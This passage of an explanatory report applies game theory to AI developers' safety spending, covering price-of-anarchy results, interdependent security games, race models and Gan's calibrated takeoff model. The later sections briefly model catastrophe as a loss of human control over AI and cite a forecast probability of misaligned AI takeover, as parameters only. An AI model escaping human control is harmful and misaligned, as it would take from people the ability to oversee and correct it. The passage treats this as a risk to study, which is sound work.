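The left side is the equilibrium cost and the last bracket is the optimal cost, so the price of anarchy is at most $n$. Some games come close to this limit. Suppose three developers will each lose 100 in a catastrophe that is certain unless someone pays for a safeguard costing 101, and funding a fraction of the safeguard removes the same fraction of the risk. Each unit a developer spends reduces its own expected loss by slightly less than 1, so none of them pays. They lose 300 in total when 101 would have been enough, a ratio of 2.97.

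When developers' costs of safety work differ, the burden falls on one of them. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, show that only the player with the lowest cost invests in equilibrium, while the others free-ride. That player would also be the only one to invest in the optimum, but it would invest more. Naghizadeh and Liu also design a tax system that lowers the price of anarchy to 1, though a player may do better by opting out.

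All of this assumes that safety efforts add up, which is plausible for published research that every developer can use. It is less plausible for preventing the release of a dangerous system, because a single careless developer may be enough to release one. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* compares total-effort games with weakest-link games, in which the least protected player determines everyone's security.

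In a weakest-link version of the example, the probability of catastrophe is $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the lowest amount that any developer spends. If nobody else spends anything, a developer can't reduce the risk by spending alone, so spending nothing is an equilibrium, with certain catastrophe and a total cost of 300. All three spending 4.6 is also an equilibrium, and its total cost of 16.8 is the lowest that any joint plan can achieve. The price of anarchy is therefore 17.8, compared with 1.13 in the total-effort version, and the price of stability is 1. Here the developers can reach the best outcome if each is confident that the others will spend 4.6, whereas in the total-effort version even full confidence in each other would leave the risk three times as high as under the best joint plan.

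The players in *Security investment (failures)* can also insure themselves, which lowers their own losses without protecting anyone else. If the developers in the total-effort example all halved their losses this way, they would stop spending on prevention once the risk fell to 2%, rather than 1%.

### When care doesn't protect the careful

A developer that tests its own models thoroughly may still suffer from an accident at a rival. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, analyse this problem for airlines that decide whether to screen baggage. Screening protects an airline from bombs in the bags it checks in itself, but not from bombs in bags that arrive from another airline. In their example with two airlines, an explosion costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. Without screening, an airline has a 20% chance of an explosion from its own bags. A rival that doesn't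 screen adds a 10% chance of one from a transferred bag. A second explosion does no further damage. The expected costs, with A's first, are:

| | B screens | B doesn't screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **A doesn't screen** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

If B screens, A saves 15 by screening too. If B doesn't, screening costs A an extra 5, because A pays for protection and may still be bombed. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does. The price of anarchy is 280/185, or 1.51, and the price of stability is 1, so this is an assurance game like the one in which trust could stop the race.

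A small change in cost turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If screening costs 205, it is no longer worth it for A even if B screens, because it removes an expected loss of only 200. Neither airline screens, and each loses 280 instead of the 205 it would lose if both screened. Both ratios are now 1.37, and mutual trust would no longer help. A dispute over whether AI developers need assurance or enforcement could similarly stem from a modest disagreement about how much safety work costs them.

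Adding more airlines hardly changes the incentive to screen bags, because a bag transfers only once and any one airline receives only some of the dangerous ones. In computer networks, by contrast, Kunreuther and Heal point out that the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Suppose that protection would save a machine's owner 200 if no infection came from elsewhere, and that each unprotected machine has a separate 10% chance of infecting this one. Protection is then worth 180 with one unprotected neighbour, 24 with 20, and about 1 with 50. Developers make the same argument when they say that their own restraint is pointless because somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway. The argument is stronger the more careless rivals there are, and much weaker if there are only two or three.

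Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, calculated the loss for large random networks and found that it depends on what protection does. Strong protection shields its owner from every infection. Weak protection stops only direct attacks and does nothing about infections from neighbours. If weak protection stops every direct attack, the price of anarchy is about

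$$\frac{h^*\,\ell}{c}$$

whenever an equilibrium without protection exists. Here $c$ is the cost of protection, $\ell$ is the loss from an infection, and $h^*$ is the share of machines that end up infected when nobody pays. This share solves $h^* = 1 - (1-p)e^{-\lambda q h^*}$, where $p$ is the chance of a direct infection, $\lambda$ is the average number of neighbours, and $q$ is the chance that an infected neighbour passes the infection on.

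Lelarge and Bolot use $p = 0.01$, $\lambda = 10$ and $q = 0.5$ for one of their graphs. With these values, more than 99% of machines end up infected if nobody buys protection. Suppose an infection costs 1,000 and weak protection costs 5. Protection is then worth 10 to an owner whose neighbours all have it, but only 0.07 to one in a network where nobody does, so there is one equilibrium where everyone buys it and another where nobody does. The average cost per owner is 5 in the first and 993 in the second, so the price of anarchy is about 199 and the price of stability is 1. If protection costs 20 instead, no owner would buy it even if everyone else had it, and both ratios are about 50.

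Strong protection at the same cost of 20 gives a price of anarchy of only about 1.02, and even at a cost of 500 the ratio is about 1.2. Owners free-ride because protection is worth less to them the more of their neighbours have it, but protection becomes attractive again if an infection spreads widely. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, concludes that aligned incentives typically come with a coordination problem and a very high price of anarchy. This suggests that making safety efforts reinforce each other may not be enough.

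Better technology can also make matters worse. Lelarge and Bolot find that improving the quality of protection can reduce the number of people who buy it. With poor protection, many people have to invest before any of them is reasonably safe. Once it improves, some can stop buying it and rely on the rest.

AI has risks of both kinds. A developer can protect itself fairly well against lawsuits over its own products, which resembles strong protection. Its own testing is at best weak protection against a catastrophe that starts at a rival. The ratio of 199 doesn't apply to AI, however, because it comes from an infection spreading through thousands of machines, which has no obvious counterpart among a handful of laboratories.

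### Safety spending in the wrong place

Developers could also spend enough on safety but put the money in the wrong places. In *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020) give each defender a fixed budget to spread over the links of a network. An attacker has to get through every link on a path to reach a target, and an attack gets through a link with investment $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$. If the budgets add up to $B$, the price of anarchy is at most $e^B$, because the defenders can lose no more than everything they own, and even with the whole budget on the path to every target, they would still expect to lose a fraction $e^{-B}$ of it.

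The bound is nearly exact for a long chain. In one example, 100 defenders have assets that sit one behind another, with nearly all the value in the first asset, and they split a total budget of 5 equally. The best plan spends the whole budget on the first link, which every attack has to cross. But a defender further along is just as safe if it spends its share on the link just before its own asset, and it is an equilibrium for every defender to do this. The first link then gets 1% of the budget, and the expected damage is at least 140 times the minimum, compared with a bound of $e^5$, or about 148.

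This bound counts only damage, because the defenders always spend their whole budgets. If we also ignored spending in the example with three developers, its ratio would be 3 instead of 1.13.

Abdallah and colleagues studied defenders who misjudge probabilities as people do, overrating small risks and underrating large ones. At the level of misjudgement in one of their examples, a 1% risk would feel like about 12%. The $e^B$ bound is the same however well or badly the defenders judge risks, but misjudgement does damage even when there is only one defender. In a network with one link at each end and two parallel routes of two links between them, a defender who sees the risks correctly can put a budget of 6 on the first link and reduce the chance of a successful attack to 0.25%. A defender who misjudges them to the degree described above spreads the budget over all six links, because a little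 spending on an unprotected link seems to achieve more than it does, and this leaves the chance of a successful attack at 0.67%.

For AI, the links might be the successive safeguards between a dangerous capability and harm, such as security against theft, limits on what a model will do, and monitoring of its users. Several companies and public bodies control these safeguards, and each has reasons to reinforce the one closest to itself. Nobody has measured how much investing in any of these safeguards reduces the risk, so we can't calculate $e^B$ for the industry.

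None of these security games includes a prize. An airline doesn't win the market by skipping baggage checks, and screening costs it 185 whatever its rival does. For an AI developer, much of the downside of testing for another month is the chance that a competitor finishes first, which depends on how long the competitor tests.

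## Why might competing developers spend too little on safety?

In the simplest models of how competition affects safety, each developer decides once how much speed or money to give up for safety. The models' results differ on whether extra competitors add to the danger, and in one model firms spend more on safety than is good for their profits. The results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about who suffers when something goes wrong.

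### A race between teams

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which models a race between $n$ teams. Each team has a random capability $c$, drawn uniformly between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety level, and otherwise works.

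A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, $1-e$ if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter $\mu$ is how much capability counts. When $\mu$ is small, the teams are close together, and skimping slightly on safety can decide the race.

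The simplest case is one where no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s - (1-e)s = es$, so the cut brings a gain of $\varepsilon es/\mu$. It also makes the team's AI more dangerous if the team would have won anyway, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. In equilibrium the two are equal:

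$$\frac{es}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, each of two teams chooses a safety level of 1/2, and each of five teams chooses 1/5. Adding teams doesn't change how much a team gains by cutting safety, but it makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own cut.

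Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For $\mu = 1$, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | 2 teams, $e=1$ | 5 teams, $e=1$ | 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 5 teams, $e=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No team knows any capability** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows only its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
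| **All teams know everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every column. To see why knowledge can hurt, take the case where all capabilities are public and the best team leads the second-best by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by going below $s - \Delta$. That is worth doing if $s - \Delta$ is more than $(1-e)s$, the payoff from letting the leader win, which means if $s$ is more than $\Delta/e$. So the leader can't afford a safety above $\Delta/e$, and a narrow lead produces a dangerous AI. (For races between states, Emery-Xu, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds public information less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive.)

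Even here, adding teams can reduce the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $\mu = 5$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

A price of anarchy follows quite easily from this model if we take the teams' own total payoff as the benchmark. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out each team's expected payoff, and adding these up gives

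$$\text{average safety} \times [1 + (n-1)(1-e)]$$

The best joint plan is complete safety. The bracket is the same in both outcomes and cancels, so the ratio is 1 divided by average safety. When teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the ratio is $en/\mu$ at the equilibrium where they all choose the same safety. If $e$ and $\mu$ are both 1, that is 2 for two teams and 5 for five. The ratio grows without limit as $\mu$ approaches 0. It also depends on counting a disaster as 0 rather than as a loss, and it leaves out the public.

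### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Teams in this race can be as safe as they like, and the only drawback is lost speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed. In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size and raises the risk when the market is above it.

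A small model, which isn't theirs but has the same trade-off, produces all three results. Each of $n$ firms has resources $r$ and spends a share $s_i$ of them on speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of $r s_i$ per year. If it gets there first, doom follows with probability $s_i$, so a firm that spends everything on speed is certain to cause it. If there is no doom the winner gets 1. Doom costs every firm 1, whoever caused it. With a discount rate $\rho$, firm $i$'s expected payoff from the race is

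$$U_i = \frac{r\left[s_i(1-s_i) - \sum_j s_j^2\right]}{\rho + r\sum_j s_j}$$

The first term in the bracket is the prize and the sum is the harm from doom, which can come from any firm.

When firm $i$ reaches AGI, it gains 1 with probability $1-s_i$ and loses 1 with probability $s_i$, an average of $1-2s_i$. It also gives up the rest of the race, which was worth $U_i$ to it. The firm therefore picks the $s_i$ that maximizes $s_i(1 - 2s_i - U_i)$, and the first-order condition is

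$$1 - 4s_i - U_i = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad s_i = \frac{1-U_i}{4}$$

A firm spends less on speed when it expects to gain from the race, because it has those gains to protect, and more when it expects the race to leave it worse off.

Fragmentation raises the risk of doom by lowering $U_i$, because each firm is less likely to win the prize but still loses 1 if doom occurs. Suppose the discount rate is 5% a year and the whole industry would take an average of one year to reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. A single firm would put 12% of its resources into speed, and the risk of doom would also be 12%. If the same resources were split between two firms, the risk would be 21%, rising to 25% with three firms, 28% with five and 30% with ten.

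In this example, the critical market size is three firms. Each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the winner avoids doom three times out of four, so each firm's expected prize is 1/4. Its expected loss from doom is also 1/4, so the expected value of AGI to each firm is zero. With five firms, each expects −0.11 from the race. But a firm that stopped while the other four continued would expect −0.23, because it could no longer win and would still face the doom they might cause.

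Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Asked why firms would keep racing, she answers, "Because other firms are racing." Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support common rules out of self-interest, which would help explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. The article also reports that a firm can gain from a credible promise to be more careful, because its rivals should respond by slowing down. In the small model, such a promise makes the race worth more to the rivals, who then spend less on speed according to the first-order condition.

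The effect of extra resources depends on whether $U_i$ is positive or negative. Richer firms reach AGI sooner, so discounting shrinks its value less. This raises $U_i$ and makes firms more careful if that value is positive, but lowers $U_i$ and makes them less careful if it is negative. When each firm's resources grow tenfold, from $r = 0.05$ to $r = 0.5$, the risk of doom falls from 24% to 21% with two firms, stays at 25% with three and rises from 27% to 28% with five. These changes are small, but they suggest that making computing power scarcer could raise the risk when there are few firms.

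If the benchmark is the firms' total payoff, the price of anarchy, which is the ratio of the best joint total to the equilibrium total, exists only when the number of firms is below the critical size. With two firms and $r = 0.5$, the equilibrium total is 0.29. The best joint plan puts about 9% of resources into speed and yields 0.47, so the price of anarchy is 1.6. With three firms, the equilibrium total is zero and the ratio is undefined. With more firms, the equilibrium total is negative, although a joint plan could still yield a positive total, and only the difference between the two totals is meaningful.

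*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however terrible, wouldn't stop the race. A player suffers as much from a rival's disaster as from its own, so the shared loss cancels out of the decision to move first. It cancels completely only if the danger is the same whoever gets there first. In the small model, a firm's own care affects the risk, and raising the harm a catastrophe does to each of two firms from 1 to 10 lowers the risk from 21% to about 4.5%. The expected harm to each firm still roughly doubles.

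### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

A year before that paper, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. His players each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a new technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. If $x_i$ is player $i$'s level of looseness, the probability of catastrophe is $F(x_{\max})$, which depends only on the most reckless player. Player $i$'s expected payoff is

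$$U_i = [1 - F(x_{\max})]\,\frac{x_i^\alpha}{\sum_j x_j^\alpha}\,\pi_i - F(x_{\max})$$

Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe and 0 if it survives without the prize, and player $i$ values the prize at $\pi_i$. The fraction is the chance of winning. When $\alpha$ is high, a player with slightly more power is almost certain to win.

The risk depends on the most reckless player, so any more careful player can loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the risk. In any equilibrium where players don't randomize, all players are therefore equally reckless. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to be as reckless as possible, because one player's caution doesn't reduce the risk if the others are reckless. Whether a safer equilibrium exists depends only on the player who values the prize most.

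This is a weakest-link game like the one with three developers, whose price of stability was 1, but it adds a prize, which can make even the best equilibrium worse. In Polborn's example, the risk rises in proportion to looseness and the prize is worth 0.1, a tenth of the loss from the catastrophe. With two players, the risk in the best equilibrium is 6.7% when $\alpha = 3$ and 42% when $\alpha = 30$. If $\alpha$ is high enough, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium without random choice, however little the players care about winning.

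The benchmark is again the players' own welfare. Neither ratio can be computed from the example. With $\alpha = 3$, each of the two players expects −0.02 in the best equilibrium, so both would be better off if the technology were impossible. If both had been very careful, each could have had almost 0.05.

In Polborn's model, players are more careful when they have more competitors, as long as no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. With five players, his formula gives a risk of 4.5% for $\alpha = 3$ and 32% for $\alpha = 30$. The formula ensures only that no player would gain from a small increase in recklessness, and some would gain from a larger one. Accounting for these larger increases raises the risks to about 4.7% and 38%, still below the two-player figures.

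Polborn's results differ from those of Armstrong and colleagues because the models make different assumptions about whose mistakes can do harm. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team's own safety cuts can hurt it only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't. In Polborn's model, every player ends up with a working product, and the most reckless one endangers itself whether or not it wins. Extra rivals there make a given cut in safety less likely to win the prize, but hardly less dangerous to the player who makes it. Which model fits AI better depends on whether the first very powerful system would decide the outcome or several companies would each have one. These models alone therefore can't show how many competitors is too many.

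### When accidents cost the developer customers

Safety can also be profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider trains a language model and $m$ competing firms use it to serve their customers. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, rather than the provider, bears the resulting fines or reputational damage, but the provider can charge more for a safer model.

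Both sides can buy safety by collecting training data. If the provider collects $n$ data points and a firm adds $k$ of its own, the firm's cost per unit sold is

$$a + \frac{b}{(k + n^\rho)^\beta}$$

Here $b$ reflects how much accidents cost, $\beta$ is how quickly data reduces them, and $\rho$ is below 1 because the provider's data suits the firm's tasks less well. Each firm tops up the provider's data until $k + n^\rho$ reaches

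$$\left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a data point and $A$ is how much the firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls.

The level that would maximize the whole industry's profit has the same form, but with a smaller number in place of $A$. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals. It counts them as a gain, while for the industry they only change hands. In Tsoy's formulas, $A$ is too large by a factor of

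$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is how similar the firms' products are. For ten firms with $\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is 4. If $\beta$ is 1, each firm then aims for twice as much safety as would be best for the industry's profits.

This excess raises the industry's combined cost of accidents and safety data by a quarter, so the price of anarchy, excluding the provider, is 1.25. A ratio above 1 can therefore come from too much safety as well as too little. A ratio of total profits would be much closer to 1, because Tsoy assumes that accident costs are small compared with the value of the products.

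Tsoy's second benchmark, market welfare, adds what consumers gain from the products. By that standard, the ten firms aim about 3% too high, while five firms would aim about 3% too low. But market welfare leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers, so even a firm above this benchmark may be spending too little from the public's point of view.

The provider, by contrast, collects too little data. Its data makes every firm safer, but it bargains with each firm over the fee and gets only part of what they gain. Suppose it charges a subscription, it has equal bargaining power and $\rho$ is 0.5. As long as the firms still add data of their own, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so customers get the same level of safety at a higher cost. If the firms add no data, the provider's shortfall makes the products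 less safe. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to collect more, but this doesn't happen when they negotiate separately.

### Who pays for the harm?

In Tsoy's market, each firm bears the losses from only its own accidents, whereas in the race models a disaster hits every developer, so a careful one gains little if a careless rival wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model can be used to test how much this matters. With five teams that know no capabilities, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk is 60% when a disaster ruins everyone. Suppose instead that a disaster ruins only the team that causes it, and the others get the 0.5 they would get from a rival's success. A losing team then gets 0.5 for certain, so winning is worth only $s - 0.5$ more, where $s$ is the winner's safety level. In equilibrium $s - 0.5$ equals 1/5, which gives a safety of 0.7 and a risk of 30%.

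Changing who bears the loss from a disaster therefore halves the risk in this case. (With $e = 1$ it would change nothing, because losing would already be as bad as a disaster.) The remaining 30% is there because safety still slows a team down. In Tsoy's market, firms spend money on safety but don't fall behind in a race by doing so, and safety attracts customers. If accidents cost the firms nothing, however, $b$ would be zero and they would have no reason to buy safety data.

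Competition for customers may push AI companies to spend heavily on keeping their chatbots from giving bad advice. But Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, where most of the loss would fall on rivals and the public. A large budget for preventing bad advice is therefore weak evidence that a company spends enough on preventing a catastrophe.

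## How much faster do rival developers go than under a common rule?

The models in the last section mostly treat speed and safety as a single choice, so they can't show how many months competition takes off the development of AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the time directly. Three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, a limit on research that binds all of them equally, they would take 69 months, and the probability would be about 6%. Gan assumes the racing figures and calculates the ones for the common rule, so the result that rivals go nearly four times as fast is only as reliable as those assumptions.

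### A race measured in months

Gan's takeoff period begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan measures progress through it with a capability index $F$ that runs from 0 to 1. Each laboratory divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among capability research, safety research and serving customers. It picks one share $x$ for capability research and keeps it for the whole period. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

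Each laboratory's compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research, so at a constant share research capacity doubles every twelve months. After $T$ months, a laboratory has accumulated capacity in proportion to $\sqrt{x}\,(2^{T/12}-1)$. Reaching the end takes the same total on every path, and a laboratory with a 50% share gets there in 18 months, so the arrival date solves

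$$\sqrt{x}\,(2^{T/12}-1) = \sqrt{0.5}\,(2^{18/12}-1)$$

Halving the research share to 25% delays arrival only to month 22, because the slower laboratory does more of its work after its compute has grown. A share of 0.06% gives the 69 months.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge $S$ at a steady rate, regardless of how fast capability advances. A year of this research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

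The catastrophe in the model is a loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the rate per month at which it occurs, given that it hasn't occurred yet:

$$\text{hazard} = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term, $h(F)$, is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, which accumulates every month. The second is the danger of training a stronger system, which depends on how far capability advances, where $\dot F$ is the advance per month. The cumulative hazard $H$ is the total over the takeoff period, and the probability of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. A probability of 75% corresponds to an $H$ of about 1.39. Three quarters of this hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff, when capability covers the second half of its range.

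Delay therefore has two opposite effects. Each level of capability arrives when people know more about safety, but the laboratory also spends longer at each level. Gan defines the value of a month, $V$, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. At the racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers the hazard by 0.108 and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026, so $V$ is about 0.083 (8.3% a month), with the difference due to rounding. If all three laboratories took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%. In the main calibration, $V$ shrinks as the laboratories slow down, because there is less hazard left to remove.

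A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all of them. If there isn't one, each laboratory has a business worth $B$, and one of them also wins a prize $\Pi$ for commercial leadership. With $N$ laboratories, the chance that laboratory $n$ wins depends on when it arrives relative to the others:

$$p_n = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_n}}{\sum_m e^{-\kappa T_m}}$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, being a year ahead of a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating it by 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together. Delaying every laboratory by a year leaves their chances unchanged.

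Laboratory $n$ maximizes

$$U_n = e^{-H_{\text{ind}}}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(B + \Pi p_n)$$

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe occurs at any laboratory. The second discounts the payoff for arriving late, at a rate $r$ of 0.25% a month, or 3% a year. The industry's hazard $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the average of the hazards that the laboratories' chosen speeds would produce, so with three laboratories, each controls a third of it.

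### When is another month of delay worth it?

Suppose all the laboratories use the same research share and one of them considers arriving a month later. The delay costs it $r$ through discounting. It lowers the hazard from its own systems, but these account for only one $N$th of the industry's hazard, so its payoff rises by $V/N$ rather than $V$. It also makes the laboratory less likely to win the prize. When each has a chance of $1/N$, a month's delay lowers that chance by $\kappa(N-1)/N^2$. As a fraction of the laboratory's expected stake, the loss is

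$$\frac{\Pi\,\kappa(N-1)/N^2}{B+\Pi/N} = \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}$$

where $\pi = \Pi/(\Pi+NB)$ is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The laboratory is in equilibrium when the gain from delay equals the two losses. Setting $V/N$ equal to their sum and multiplying by $N$ gives the condition for a race:

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

If the prize went to a laboratory drawn at random, regardless of arrival dates, $\kappa$ would be zero and the condition would be $V = Nr$. Under a common rule, all the laboratories delay together, so they get the full benefit $V$ and none falls behind. The best common share therefore satisfies $V = r$.

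With three laboratories and a prize worth half the industry's value, the required value of a month is 0.25% under the common rule, 0.75% without the contest and 8.3% in a race. If one racing laboratory delayed by a month on its own, it would gain 2.75% from the lower hazard, but lose 0.25% to discounting and 2.5% from its worse chance at the prize. If all three delayed by a month, each would gain 8.3% and lose only 0.25% to discounting.

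Gan also considers laboratories that still compete for the prize but count all the hazard from their own research instead of a third of it. Their condition is $V = r + \kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, which comes to 2.75%. The four cases have these results (the 37 months follow from the formula for arrival dates):

| | Value of a month at which labs stop slowing | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
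|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Contest, but each lab counts all its own hazard** | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule isn't an equilibrium. At a research share of 0.06%, another month of delay is worth far less than 8.3%, so each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

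More competitors make this race faster, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Two laboratories would put 11% of their compute into research and face a 53% risk, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. In these comparisons, Gan holds the industry's hazard at any common speed constant, so each laboratory is responsible for a smaller share of it as more join. If each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, research shares can fall as competitors join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

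### How much of the gap does the prize explain?

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The gap comes from the contest for the prize and the externality from the shared hazard.

If we remove the contest first, the probability drops from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the full gap between 75% and 6%. If we remove the externality first, the probability drops to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, a step that is only 39% of the gap. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65%.

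The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects. A laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard it creates will accept a month of delay only if the month is three times as valuable as it would otherwise need to be, whatever the laboratory's reason for hurrying. The contest therefore adds 7.5 percentage points to the required value of a month with the externality, but only 2.5 without it. Neither order is more correct, and quoting 91% alone would make the externality look nearly irrelevant.

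Even the average depends heavily on how dangerous development is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, refitting the model so that the laboratories still race at a 50% share. Under the common rule, the research share is then 0.72%, the risk is 3.8%, and the takeoff period is about 48 months by the arrival formula. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second and 44% on average, so the externality accounts for more than half on average.

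This happens because Gan chooses $\kappa$ to make the model produce a 50% research share, rather than measuring the strength of the contest. The contest has to account for whatever part of a month's value at that share discounting and the externality don't explain. With a 75% risk, a month is worth 8.3%, of which they explain 0.75%. With a 25% risk, a month is worth only 1.7%, which leaves about 1% for the contest. That implies a $\kappa$ of about 0.01, at which a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by only about 1.12, instead of 2.5, although nothing about the market for AI has changed. Evidence on how much a head start is worth would therefore be a useful check on the risk assumption.

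### The loss as a ratio

Gan reports probabilities and dates rather than a price of anarchy, but the payoff formula allows a similar ratio. When all the laboratories use the same share, their payoffs add up to

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(\Pi+NB)$$

The last factor is the same in a race and under the common rule, so it cancels, leaving the probability of survival multiplied by the discount for time. With a 75% risk, this gives 0.25 × 0.956 = 0.239 for the race and 0.942 × 0.842 = 0.793 for the common rule. The ratio is about 3.3, so the laboratories lose roughly 70% of what they could have had under the common rule. With a 25% risk, the race gives 0.717 and the common rule 0.853, a ratio of only about 1.2.

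The same arithmetic shows that the two forces strongly reinforce each other. With a 75% risk, the ratio would be about 1.03 with only the externality and about 1.3 with only the contest, but it is 3.3 with both.

The ratio is only 1.2 for a race that raises the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 25%, because the laboratories count only the loss of their own stakes as the harm from a catastrophe. With a 25% probability of catastrophe, racing laboratories still get 72% of the industry's full undiscounted value, so no plan could improve on that by a factor of more than 1.4. Damage to the public worth about three times the industry's total value would be enough to leave the ratio undefined in this case, compared with about a third of that value when the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

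These ratios may understate the price of anarchy, because Gan establishes neither the joint optimum nor the worst equilibrium. The benchmark is the best plan that sets the same share for every laboratory, and a plan with different shares might do better. Gan checks numerically that no laboratory would gain by departing from the equilibrium, but doesn't prove that there are no other equilibria. A better plan or a worse equilibrium would raise the ratio, so 3.3 is a lower limit on the price of anarchy within the calibrated model.

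Letting research shares vary over time can improve the plan too. Suppose a foreign rival makes it too risky to delay by more than 12 months. The best constant share is then 7.7%, which gives a takeoff period of 30 months and a 47% risk, and the common rule is better than racing by a factor of only about 2.1. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows that a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute, because its compute has quadrupled in the meantime. If all the laboratories stopped capability research for the first year and then followed that path, they would also finish in month 30, but with a 40% risk. The risk is lower because they would spend the extra year at the least dangerous level and reach every later level with an extra year of safety knowledge.

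### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of regulatory proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gives the numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan uses them as a scenario, with 25% as a lower case because Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave that probability in 2022 for a misaligned AI takeover by 2100.

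The rate at which safety knowledge grows has even weaker support. In the AI Futures Project's example, the risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assigns this 40% more specifically to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that far. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms.

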